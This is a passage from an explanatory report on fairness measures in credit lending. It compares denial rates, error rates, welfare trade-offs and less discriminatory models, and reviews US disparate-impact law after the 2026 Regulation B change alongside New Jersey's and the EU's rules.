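A fairness constraint need not change lending much. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimated the cost of applying equal opportunity to neighborhoods instead of races. It used US credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 to compare people in low- and moderate-income areas, where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's, with everyone else.

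Meursault and colleagues built their own credit scores and imagined a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. With a single cutoff that maximized profit, the lender approved 91% of creditworthy people outside lower-income areas and 85% of those inside them. The scores did not use location, but they predicted default less accurately in lower-income areas.

They then lowered the cutoff for the lower-income areas until about 91% of creditworthy people qualified in both places. They left the other cutoff unchanged, which avoided levelling down because nobody lost a loan. The original method of Hardt and colleagues would also have raised that other cutoff slightly to protect profit.

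Closing the gap reduced simulated profit by about 0.6% with the more advanced of two scoring models. Replacing the simpler model with the advanced one had raised profit by about 1%, so a lender that introduced the advanced model and the lower cutoff together could close the gap and still earn more than before. Meursault and colleagues also examined smaller reductions in the cutoff, a third or two-thirds as large, for a regulator that wants to limit the cost.

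A lower cutoff also approves more people who will default, and the 0.6% cost to the lender does not include the harm to them. The study could not measure that harm because it inferred whether people would repay a new loan from how they handled their existing debts, and it could not observe how the new loan would change their finances.

In the model of Liu and colleagues, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so the people it newly approves would mostly have a somewhat lower chance. If a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default subtracts 150, borrowers with more than a two-thirds chance of repayment would gain on average and those with less would lose. The model is only a rough guide, but a lender that tried this policy could check the results by tracking the new borrowers' scores and missed payments on all their debts, and comparing them with similar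 applicants just below the new cutoff.

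## When is an unequal denial rate unfair, in ethics and in law?

The lender in the main example refuses 16% of group A and 28% of group B, with the same error rates in both. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether group B has a valid complaint, because they have different views of what a lender owes the people it turns away.

Until July 2026, US federal credit regulations let people challenge a lending practice that harmed one group more than others, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The regulator now says the underlying statute never allowed such claims, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits dispute this.

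### If only wrongful refusals count

On one view, a lender is unfair to a group only if it refuses the group's creditworthy members more often than other creditworthy people. Group B then has no grounds for complaint, because creditworthy people in both groups have a 10% chance of refusal. This view assumes that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, that the repayment records are sound, and that a lender is not responsible for the reasons some people can't repay.

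The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, has a similar aim. Congress wrote in 1974 that lenders should make credit "equally available to all creditworthy customers". The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opens one of the current lawsuits, quotes this phrase.

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe object that the leading fairness criteria legitimize any inequality that someone can attribute to "merit", and that they cover only how the algorithm treats people, not the inequality around it. In lending, merit means repayment, which depends partly on luck and family money. A lender that makes no mistakes about who will repay satisfies equal opportunity, whatever caused the difference in repayment between the groups.

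A defender can reply that a lender is the wrong institution to correct that difference. If it makes loans it expects to lose money on, it has to recover the losses from its owners or from other borrowers, some of whom may be poor themselves. A grant funded by taxes would spread the cost more fairly. This reply is weaker when the lender's own high prices or past refusals helped lower the group's repayment rate.

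### If repayment rates carry past injustice

Suppose two people with the same income each face a $2,000 car repair. One borrows the money from parents who own a house. The other's parents never owned a house because lenders refused to lend in their neighborhood, so the second person pays for the repair and misses two loan payments. A credit file records the missed payments but not the reason. On a second view, a lender that relies on such records continues the earlier injustice, even if it predicts repayment correctly.

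On this view, part of the denial gap may be fair. Suppose that without past exclusion, 80% of group B would repay instead of 70%. With the same error rates, the lender would then refuse 22% of B, so 6 points of the 12-point gap come from the exclusion and 6 from something else. In practice, nobody can divide the gap this precisely, because that requires knowing how often people would have repaid in a fairer society.

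In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2021), Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi examine when this kind of argument supports equal approval rates. They conclude that knowing whether the differences between groups are unjust is not enough to decide whether to require parity. They give two counterexamples to the natural view that rates should be equal if, and only if, those differences come from unjust social conditions or measurement errors.

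Equalizing denial rates calls for caution because it can lead to loans that harm the borrowers. To equalize the rates without refusing anyone else in A, the lender must approve 120 of the 280 people it now refuses in B. If it chose them at random, about 30 would repay and 90 would default. Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower, a default −1 and a refusal 0. The extra loans would then leave group B worse off by 60 units. A careful lender would choose better than at random, but at least half of the new borrowers would have to repay for the group to break even.

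Supporters of parity can answer that refusals also harm applicants. If each refusal does more than half as much harm as a repaid loan does good, even the randomly chosen loans help group B on average. Supporters can also point out that a lender can change the loan instead of just lowering its cutoff, for instance by charging less interest or adding a grant toward the down payment.

US law has long allowed this approach through special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that under the new regulation, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The rules for nonprofit programs have not changed.

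### If welfare is what matters

A third approach is to ask how well off each lending policy leaves people. Gupta and colleagues imagine a social planner who calculates the average welfare U of each group and then applies a theory of justice. An egalitarian planner minimizes the gap, |U_A − U_B|, and a Rawlsian planner maximizes the welfare of the worse-off group, min(U_A, U_B).

The table applies both tests to the main example and three variations of it. A repaid loan again counts as +1, a default as −1 and a refusal as 0. In the last row, the lender gets better information about group B, so it approves half of the creditworthy people it used to refuse and refuses half of the defaulters it used to approve.

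| Policy | Gap in denial rates | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Gap in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12 points | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 120 extra loans in B, chosen at random | 0 points | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 120 fewer loans to creditworthy people in A | 0 points | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Better information about B | 13 points | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The egalitarian planner chooses to make fewer loans in A, although nobody gains from it. The Rawlsian planner chooses better information, which gives B its highest welfare even though the gap in denial rates grows slightly. Both policies that equalize denial rates leave B no better off than before.

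Lily Hu and Yiling Chen show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020) that a stricter parity requirement can make both groups worse off. Someone who always prefers the "fairer" model would therefore sometimes reject a policy that is better for some people and worse for none. Kasy and Abebe also want to measure how an algorithm affects inequality, including inequality within each group, which comparisons between groups leave out.

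The choice of principle also affects the lender's profit. In the German credit data that Gupta and colleagues used, lending rules with a separate cutoff for each group could meet the Rawlsian aim while keeping about 98% of the maximum profit. Making welfare completely equal reduced profit to below 75% of the maximum.

These calculations depend heavily on the value assigned to each outcome. If a default does the borrower no harm, the 120 extra loans in B raise its welfare from 0.63 to 0.66 instead of lowering it. A regulator could therefore settle the result in advance by choosing how much harm to assign to a default. An individual may also have a fair complaint about a policy that is good for their group. In the invented population that Wilms and Heitz studied, the best rule for equalizing average benefit sometimes rejected the people most likely to succeed.

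Part of the reply is that simpler criteria also assign values, but less openly, as the cost tables for demographic parity and equal opportunity show. Gupta and colleagues want lenders, regulators and other stakeholders to see the available trade-offs before choosing a policy, and do not try to identify a single correct one. Seeing the trade-offs makes the disagreement easier to discuss, but someone still has to decide how bad a default is for the borrower.

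### How US law has tested a denial gap

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. In "disparate treatment", a lender treats people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. In "disparate impact", a lender applies the same policy to everyone, but the policy disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender can't adequately justify it. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and federal regulators adopted the concept for credit in 1977.

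Kumar and colleagues describe how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The person suing identifies a specific policy and shows that it has a disproportionate effect. The lender can then defend the policy as a legitimate business necessity. If the lender succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose a lender requires two years in the same job and approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. It defends the requirement by showing that people who change jobs default more often. The applicants might answer that two years of continuous work, even for different employers, predicts repayment just as well and would raise the Black approval rate to 70%. The dispute is about whether the lender needs the stricter requirement, and the applicants don't have to prove that the lender meant to exclude anyone.

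A common benchmark for the initial disparity is the four-fifths rule, also called the 80% rule, which comes from employment law. It treats an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. For three of the lenders described earlier, all of which satisfy equalized odds, the ratios are:

| Lender | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
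| Main example | 84% | 72% | 0.86 |
| More cautious | 46% | 38% | 0.83 |

Only the lender that makes no mistakes falls below the benchmark. The cautious lender passes, although it refuses half of all creditworthy applicants. The ratio of 0.83 for Black and white home buyers in 2024 would also pass. The benchmark is lenient when lenders approve most applicants. A lender that approved 95% of one group and 80% of another would pass with a ratio of 0.84, despite refusing the second group four times as often.

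Courts do not usually decide a credit case on this ratio alone. According to Kumar and colleagues, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, because lenders have information about creditworthiness. Federal agencies have likewise preferred statistics that control for creditworthiness. This approach is closer to conditional demographic parity than to equal opportunity, because "qualified" here means having a good enough income, credit score and so on at the time of application, while equal opportunity depends on whether people would have repaid.

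When Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores for having a disparate impact. This was partly because regulators interpreted business necessity generously, and partly because lenders could credibly argue that scores gave minority applicants more access to credit than older methods did.

Missing data make such cases even harder. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about an applicant's race, so even approval rates by race are unknown. The federal regulator has sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses.

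### Why a denial gap failed in the Wells Fargo case

Even before the federal change, a large denial gap did not guarantee success in court. In 2022, Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo had approved a smaller share of refinancing applications from Black homeowners than from white homeowners. Plaintiffs then sued in federal court in California and asked to represent minority applicants as a class, but the court refused on August 5, 2025.

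*When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (Chernin, Oka and Oswald, 2025) reports that, in a case against Wells Fargo, the court found that the plaintiffs had focused on the disparity in denial rates without presenting class-wide evidence that the bank caused it. The ruling was about whether the applicants could sue together, so it did not establish that the bank had treated them fairly.

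Chernin and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, defend this caution about denial gaps with the example of a lender that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy. If bankruptcies are more common in one group, the lender refuses a larger share of that group, but the gap can disappear when an analyst compares people with the same bankruptcy history.

That comparison suggests that the lender treats similar people alike, which answers a claim of disparate treatment. Under a claim of disparate impact, the lender would still have to justify the bankruptcy rule, because that policy causes the gap.

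Chernin and colleagues also examined ten large mortgage lenders in 2024. Public data explained at most 56% of the variation in any lender's decisions, and often much less. They conclude that confirming a suspicion of discrimination usually requires reading individual loan files. Still, an estimated racial gap can be accurate even when the data explain little of the variation, because missing information distorts the estimate only if it affects lending decisions and differs by race, as bankruptcy does in their example. That distortion could make the gap look too small as well as too large.

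### The federal change of July 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements ECOA. For almost fifty years, the regulation indicated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the test, and the rule took effect on July 21. The new text states that the test does not apply under ECOA.

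The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out the legal argument against disparate-impact claims under ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under employment, age discrimination and housing laws after examining the wording of each, but it has never decided whether ECOA allows them. The Act bars discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the CFPB finds no language in it about effects. The CFPB also notes that the 1977 regulation relied solely on congressional committee reports. The 2026 rule also follows a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal and adopted it unchanged.

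The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued on May 27, 2026. They point out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* when describing barriers to employment that have discriminatory effects. This argument has a weakness, because the phrase comes from the Court's opinion, and the employment law itself also forbids practices that "adversely affect" workers, a clause that ECOA lacks.

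Their evidence about what Congress intended is stronger. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Federal agencies jointly endorsed disparate-impact claims in 1994. Bills in 1995 and 1997 would have stopped people from relying on statistics about effects without evidence of intent, but neither passed. Bills fail for many reasons, so these failures are weak evidence on their own, but together with decades of consistent practice they support the view that Congress knew how regulators read the law and left it unchanged. The outcome may therefore depend on how much weight judges give to a statute's history when its text does not mention effects.

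The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides have until January 12, 2027 to file their written arguments. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The new rule was still in force in early December 2026.

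### What lenders can still be liable for

The rule does not end disparate-impact claims in mortgage lending. The Supreme Court allowed them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal can't overturn the Court's decision. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the rule will have its largest effects on credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending.

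Borrowers can also still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA itself. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains that they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Judges can do so because, since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

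Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including deliberately using an apparently neutral factor as a stand-in for race or sex. This limits how a lender can equalize error rates. A lender that gave Black and white applicants different cutoffs, as the method of Hardt and colleagues requires, would be treating them differently because of race.

Removing race from the model may not solve the problem. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a model trained to be fairer arrived at different cutoffs for different groups without access to group membership. A court could ask whether a lender that trained a model for this purpose had intentionally used neutral factors as stand-ins for race.

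Other parts of the change affect people who never apply and so aren't counted in denial rates. Regulation B used to prohibit "acts or practices" that would discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. That ban now covers only statements, including images, so a lender's decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer violate it by themselves.

In a separate rule of May 1, 2026, the CFPB reduced the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists prices, reasons for denial and detailed racial and ethnic categories among the items the agency removed. An auditor who has figures only for Asian-owned businesses as a whole can't tell whether lenders refuse Vietnamese owners more often than Chinese owners.

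### New Jersey's opposite approach

States can set their own rules, and New Jersey has moved in the other direction. On December 15, 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a regulation that spells out disparate-impact liability under state law, including for home loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a national trade group, sued on September 3, 2026 to block it. Lee (2026) reports in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* that the association's lawyers call the state's system "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation".

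Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarizes the association's account of the rule. A person challenging a lender could use national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas the federal approach, according to the association, puts that burden on the challenger.

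Comparing a lender's borrowers with census figures, rather than with its applicants, could considerably change the disparity found. Suppose 30% of a city's residents are Black but only 10% of a lender's applicants are, and the lender approves 80% of applicants of each race. Its approval rates show no gap, but the Black share of its borrowers is a third of the Black share of the population. The comparison with residents might expose a lender that discourages Black people from applying, but it might also count against a lender because Black residents prefer a competitor or are less likely to be looking for a mortgage.

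The association argues that lenders could most safely avoid liability by considering race in their decisions, which federal law forbids. It claims that the regulation violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal law. Supporters of disparate-impact rules can answer that a lender may be able to narrow a gap by replacing an unnecessary requirement for everyone, as in the two-year job rule example. The association's argument is more persuasive where every useful predictor of repayment also produces a gap. No judge had ruled on the claims when Romero reported on the suit the day after it was filed.

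### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the scoring system as well as the lender's decisions. Its AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as "high-risk", with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems to allow human oversight. The Act does not require equal approval rates or equal error rates, and it sets no numerical limit on bias.

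These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and those for credit scoring now begin on December 2, 2027.

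## What should decision-makers measure instead?

Decision-makers need a small set of measures because no single rate describes what a lending policy does to people. The set needs to cover applicants from their first contact with a lender to their finances years later. It should include error rates because they help explain why outcomes differ.

US lenders largely choose their own measures. Black, Bogen and colleagues (*The Fair Lending Model*, 2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on fair lending. All the regulated lenders they heard about had a fair-lending team, but the tests varied widely, and participants complained that regulators had given little concrete guidance. One institution compared a model's predicted default rates with each group's past default rates and considered the model low risk if it did not widen the difference. An accurate model would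 pass that test no matter how many people in each group the lender refused.

### A set of measures

| Measure | What it shows | Data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate, gap and number refused | Who goes without a loan | Applications and decisions | It does not show who would have repaid |
| False denial rate, given as a range | How many creditworthy people the lender refuses | Repayment records, plus a trial or assumptions about refused applicants | It is always zero if the auditor counts only borrowers |
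| Default rate among borrowers | Who ends up with a debt they can't repay | Loan records | Averages can differ even if the lender applies one standard |
| Price and loan size | What an approval is worth | Loan terms and the amount requested | A raw gap mixes differences in risk with unequal treatment |
| Drop-out before a decision | Who gives up on the process | Records of unfinished and withdrawn applications | Some people leave because they found a better offer |
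| Share refused by every lender | Who is shut out of the market | Records linked across lenders | It omits people who stopped applying |
| Later credit and wealth | Whether the loan helped | Credit records or surveys over several years | Other events also change people's finances |

The number of people denied matters as well as the denial rate. If group A in the main example were ten times as large as group B, the lender would deny 1,600 people in A and 280 in B. Better screening might then help more people in A than in B, even though B has the higher denial rate.

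Loan prices need a separate test. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) proposes one based on how loans turn out, and warns that even a neutral algorithm can favor one group if it systematically misjudges risk. For example, if a lender earns more per dollar on loans to group B than on loans to group A after counting defaults, group B's borrowers may be paying more than their risk justifies.

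### Why error rates stay in the set

*Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) describes a lender that uses highly accurate scores for one group and coin flips for another. Suppose half the applicants in each group are creditworthy and the lender approves half of each group, so both denial rates are 50%. In the group with accurate scores, every creditworthy applicant gets a loan, while in the other group half of the creditworthy applicants are refused and half of the borrowers default. Comparing denial rates would not show this difference, but comparing false denial rates would, since they are 0% in the first group and 50% in the second.

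Error rates can also help a lender choose a remedy. If denial rates differ but both error rates match, the groups repay at different rates, and the lender should ask whether its prices or loan terms contribute to the difference. If creditworthy people in one group are refused more often than in the other, the lender should look for missing information, an unnecessary requirement or a stricter standard.

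### The main example on one page

The table below applies the full set of measures to the lender with 1,000 applicants in each group. Rows marked with an asterisk use additional invented figures because they cannot be calculated from approvals and repayments alone.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True false denial rate | 10% | 10% |
| True false approval rate | 30% | 30% |
| **Equalized odds** | **Pass** | **Pass** |
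| Denial rate | 16% | 28% |
| People refused | 160 | 280 |
| False denial rate the lender's records allow | 0–16.5% | 0–30.8% |
| Default rate among borrowers | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| Average interest rate* | 9% | 13% |
| Share of the requested amount lent* | 95% | 85% |
| Left before a decision* | 9% | 23% |
| Refused by every lender* | 8% | 21% |
| Average change in credit score* | +56 | +34 |

For the drop-out row, 1,100 people in A and 1,300 in B started an application. For the market row, each refused applicant tries one other lender, which refuses half of those in A and three-quarters of those in B. The last row is an average over all applicants, with 75 points added for a repaid loan and 150 subtracted for a default, as in the model of Liu and colleagues.

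Equalized odds holds exactly, yet group B does worse in every row below it. The differences in denial and default follow from the groups' repayment base rates. The differences in price, loan size, drop-out and market do not follow from the error rates and could have favored either group, so someone has to measure them.

### Two policies compared

Suppose the lender is considering two changes, each applying the same rules to everyone. One is a looser limit, which accepts somewhat riskier applicants. The other is to ask applicants for bank-account records, which improve the lender's predictions for both groups but help more in B, where credit files are thinner. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default costs it 4. In cells with two figures, A's comes first.

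| Measure | Now | Looser limit | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denial rate | 10%, 10% | 6%, 6% | 9%, 5% |
| False approval rate | 30%, 30% | 40%, 40% | 28%, 20% |
| **Equalized odds** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Fail** |
| Denial rate | 16%, 28% | 11.4%, 22.2% | 15.3%, 27.5% |
| Creditworthy people refused | 90, 70 | 54, 42 | 81, 35 |
| Borrowers who default | 30, 90 | 40, 120 | 28, 60 |
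| Default rate among borrowers | 3.6%, 12.5% | 4.5%, 15.4% | 3.3%, 8.3% |
| Refused by every lender | 8%, 21% | 6%, 17% | 8%, 21% |
| Average change in credit score | +56, +34 | +57, +31 | +57, +41 |
| Lender's net gain | 960 | 864 | 1,132 |

The additional information is better for group B than the looser limit. It gets loans to 35 more creditworthy people and prevents 30 defaults, while the looser limit gets loans to only 28 more and causes 30 more defaults. The lender also gains if the records cost less per application than about 9% of what it earns on a repaid loan.

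This policy lowers both error rates in both groups. An auditor who insisted on equalized odds would still reject it, because the two groups' error rates no longer match. An auditor who looked only at the denial gap would also reject it, because the gap grows from 12 points to 12.2.

The looser limit gives loans to 27 more creditworthy people in group A than better information does, and it leaves fewer people in either group without a lender. Someone who thinks refusals do great damage might therefore prefer it. But it would be better for group B's average credit score only if each refusal lowered an applicant's score by about 180 points, more than the 150 points assumed for a default.

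The lender would still need a trial before adopting the policy everywhere, because some applicants might drop out when asked for bank records. If more than about 5% of group B's creditworthy applicants dropped out for this reason, fewer of them would get loans than now. This would show up in the drop-out row but not in the error rates.

### A procedure for choosing a policy

The comparison above follows a procedure that a lender could repeat for any model or rule:

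1. List the people the policy affects, including those who never finish an application, and write down what each result costs them. Borrowers and people the lender has refused should have a say in these values.
2. Choose the subgroups before looking at the results, and set a minimum size for each.
3. Compare several feasible policies on the full set of measures, along with the lender's gain or loss. Include the current policy.
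4. Repeat the comparison with different values for a default and a refusal, to see whether the choice changes.
5. Introduce the chosen policy for a random part of the applicants, where the law and the risk to borrowers allow.
6. Track drop-outs and prices from the start, and defaults and later credit for at least as long as the loans usually take to go wrong.
7. Revise the policy if the results differ from the forecast, and record the reason.

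Gupta and colleagues compare policies by scoring each one on both the lender's utility and the social planner's principle of justice. They call the method "first-see-then-design" because the people involved see which combinations of the two scores are achievable before anyone imposes a fairness constraint.

The policies worth considering are those on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other available policy improves one of the two results without worsening the other. In the example, better information gives the lender a net gain of 1,132 and the worse-off group an average score change of +41. Both results are better than under either alternative, so neither alternative is on the frontier.

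Gupta and colleagues also find that a lender can sometimes reach better combinations by making decisions partly at random near the cutoff. One such rule approves an applicant whose chance of repaying is h with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(h − γ)))

where γ is the midpoint and β controls how sharply approval rises around it. With γ at 0.8 and β at 20, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying has a 50% chance of approval. At 85%, the chance of approval is 73%, and at 75% it is 27%.

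Gupta and colleagues measured how much of the area between a poor result and an ideal one each type of rule could cover. On new applicants in the German credit data, random decisions raised the coverage from 63% to 96% when the aim was equal welfare and each group had its own rule. They made almost no difference when the aim was to help the worse-off group. But with random decisions, two people with identical files can get different answers, and Gupta and colleagues accept that such rules must be morally acceptable before anyone uses them.

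The frontier can also serve as a benchmark for an existing lender. Wilms and Heitz show that the frontier does not depend on how engineers build the model. To locate it, an analyst needs only the values assigned to each result, a fairness measure and a good estimate of how repayment chances are distributed in each group. A lender far from the frontier could in principle be fairer without being worse off.

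This benchmark has two limits in lending. It allows a separate cutoff for each group, so a lender that must apply the same rule to everyone may be unable to reach it. It also assumes that the available information is fixed. In the example, adding bank-account records moves the frontier, so a lender can be at the frontier for its current data and still have a better option.

### Searching for less discriminatory models

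Many models can predict repayment about equally well while refusing different people. A "less discriminatory algorithm" serves the lender's purpose about as well as the current model, with a smaller disparity. Lenders can look for one by adjusting the settings of a single type of model, which Samad and colleagues call a "vertical" search. Samad and colleagues propose starting with a "horizontal" search, which compares different types of model and takes less computing.

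Samad and colleagues tried five types of model on US mortgage applications from 2021. An imaginary lender used each model to rank applicants and approved the safest until it had lent $1 billion. They then compared the expected value of the loans with the share of Black applicants refused.

The equal-opportunity gap between Black and white applicants varied widely by model. It was 5 points for a method that compares each applicant with the most similar past cases, 6 for logistic regression and 24 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On another error-rate measure, the random forest seemed to disadvantage white applicants. Yet its denial rate for Black applicants was significantly higher than the other models' rates, especially when race was not an input. Samad and colleagues conclude that error-rate metrics alone may obscure how a model's decisions affect subgroups.

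The study is a useful demonstration but weak evidence about which model a lender should use. Its data had no repayment records, so it assumed that every approved applicant repaid and every refused applicant would have defaulted. An "error" in the study is therefore a disagreement with a past lender, and a model that copied every past refusal and approval would score perfectly. The study also treated denial as the positive outcome, so its equal opportunity gap does not compare creditworthy applicants. Some of the lowest denial rates for Black applicants came from models that used race, which lenders generally may not use.

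Samad and colleagues also mention an earlier project at the National Fair Housing Alliance that changed how mortgage models were trained. The change reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without making the models less accurate.

Many lenders search much less thoroughly. When Black and colleagues asked people about searches, most described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. This works poorly when inputs overlap, because a complex model can recover much of the missing information from the remaining inputs. A few firms instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best.

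How much performance a lender is willing to lose often decides the result of a search for a fairer model. Some firms accepted no loss. One vendor described model builders who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 because the original scored 0.50, on a scale that measures how well a model separates borrowers who repay from those who default. The same vendor pointed out that firms let models deteriorate by 2.5% to 5% in ordinary use before retraining them. If a loss that small does not threaten the lender's safety, it is hard to argue that the same loss should rule out a fairer model.

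The way lenders organize the work can also make it harder. Many withhold data on race from model builders to avoid any suggestion that race influenced decisions. Some model builders were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the test results, so they didn't know what to change. One firm gave its model builders a tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could use it. The interviews did not include small lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favorably.

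### Proposals to change the fair-lending test

Caro and colleagues argue that US enforcement has looked almost entirely at outcomes, such as approval rates and interest rates. They want regulators to also examine "differential validity", differences in how well a lender's decisions match repayment. They measure this mainly by the gap in true-positive rates, which is the equal opportunity gap. They think the focus on outcomes can discourage lenders from adopting more accurate models, because those models may widen the gap in approvals.

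The CFPB set a precedent for using both tests in 2020. In a letter, it offered the online lender Upstart some protection from enforcement, on the condition that Upstart test its model for both adverse impact and predictive accuracy in each group.

Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, turn the idea into a formula. A lender could use a model if

α × (gap in approval rates) + β × (gaps in accuracy) ≤ A + γ × (overall performance)

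The accuracy term adds the gap in true-positive rates to the gap in true-negative rates. The true-negative rate is the share of would-be defaulters who are refused. Performance is the sum of the same two rates across all applicants. The regulator sets the weights α, β and γ and the allowance A. A model that performs better is allowed somewhat larger disparities, and a lender can check whether a model complies before using it.

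With α and β both set to 1, the policies in the example would give these results:

| | Now | Looser limit | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
| Gaps in accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Total disparity | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.242 |
| Overall performance | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.71 |

Better information has the largest total disparity because the formula includes gaps in accuracy even when they favor the disadvantaged group. Better information would do better than the looser limit only if γ were above 0.8. A regulator could fix the formula by counting only the gaps that leave a protected group worse off.

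The formula also requires an estimate of how refused applicants would have repaid. Caro and Nelson suggest using those applicants' records on other debts or on loans from competitors. If regulators used competitors' loans, each lender would have a reason to lend to creditworthy people its rivals had refused, since every successful loan would count as a rival's mistake. Regulators could also make small random lending trials part of fair-lending examinations. Borrowers who defaulted in these trials would not face debt collection or be reported to credit bureaus. A regulator could also run each lender's model on a standard set of invented applicants.

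A former CFPB data scientist takes a different view of which measure should come first. Green, in *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending*, would give priority to access when a lender decides whether to approve someone, and use the adverse impact ratio to determine the response:

| Adverse impact ratio | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| Below 80% for any group | Searches for a model that reduces the disparity, and monitors error rates |
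| 80% to 90% for any group | Searches for such a model, but limits how much error rates may worsen for other groups |
| Above 90% for all groups | Takes no action, or tries to reduce gaps in error rates while staying above 90% |

The error rate Green means is the false denial rate, which he calls the false-positive rate. For models that estimate house prices, he would put accuracy first, because overvaluing a house can hurt the buyer and undervaluing it can hurt the seller.

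The main example has a ratio of 86%, so the lender would have to search for alternatives. The looser limit raises the ratio to 88%, while better information leaves it at 86%. A lender that compared policies by this ratio alone would therefore prefer the looser limit, even though it leads to more defaults in group B. Green warns against lending to people who are very likely to default, but his tiers do not include a default measure. Adding one would make the rule safer for borrowers.

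### When nobody knows the applicants' race

Lenders outside the mortgage market seldom have records of applicants' race, so many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the applicant's neighborhood. Participants told Black and colleagues that the method became a standard after the CFPB published a paper on it.

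Mistaken labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the method mislabels a fifth of the people in each group of the main example, regardless of whether the lender approved them. The denial rates then appear to be 18.4% and 25.6%, a gap of 7.2 points instead of 12. The estimated gap can also be too large. If a lender refuses more people in mostly Black neighborhoods whatever their race, a method that uses addresses to estimate race will attribute part of the difference between neighborhoods to race.

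An auditor can correct for the first problem by checking the labels against a sample of people who state their own race. Black and colleagues note that lenders have some legal room to collect this information from borrowers, but also an incentive not to, because regulators accept the estimates. Lenders have no comparable method for disability and several other protected traits, and most test only for race and sex.

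A lender that has no data on race can still directly compare subgroups defined by income, address or length of credit history, because it already has this information.

### Gaming, separate cutoffs and inherited wealth

Any measure with a target can improve without helping anyone. Suppose loan officers persuade 100 people in group B to withdraw their applications before they are refused. The lender now refuses 180 of 900 applicants, so B's denial rate falls from 28% to 20% and the adverse impact ratio rises from 86% to 95%. That would put the lender in Green's top tier without it making any more loans. But the share of B's applicants who left before a decision would rise from 23% to 31%, so the measures need to be read together. Auditors can also phone a random sample of people who withdrew and ask why.

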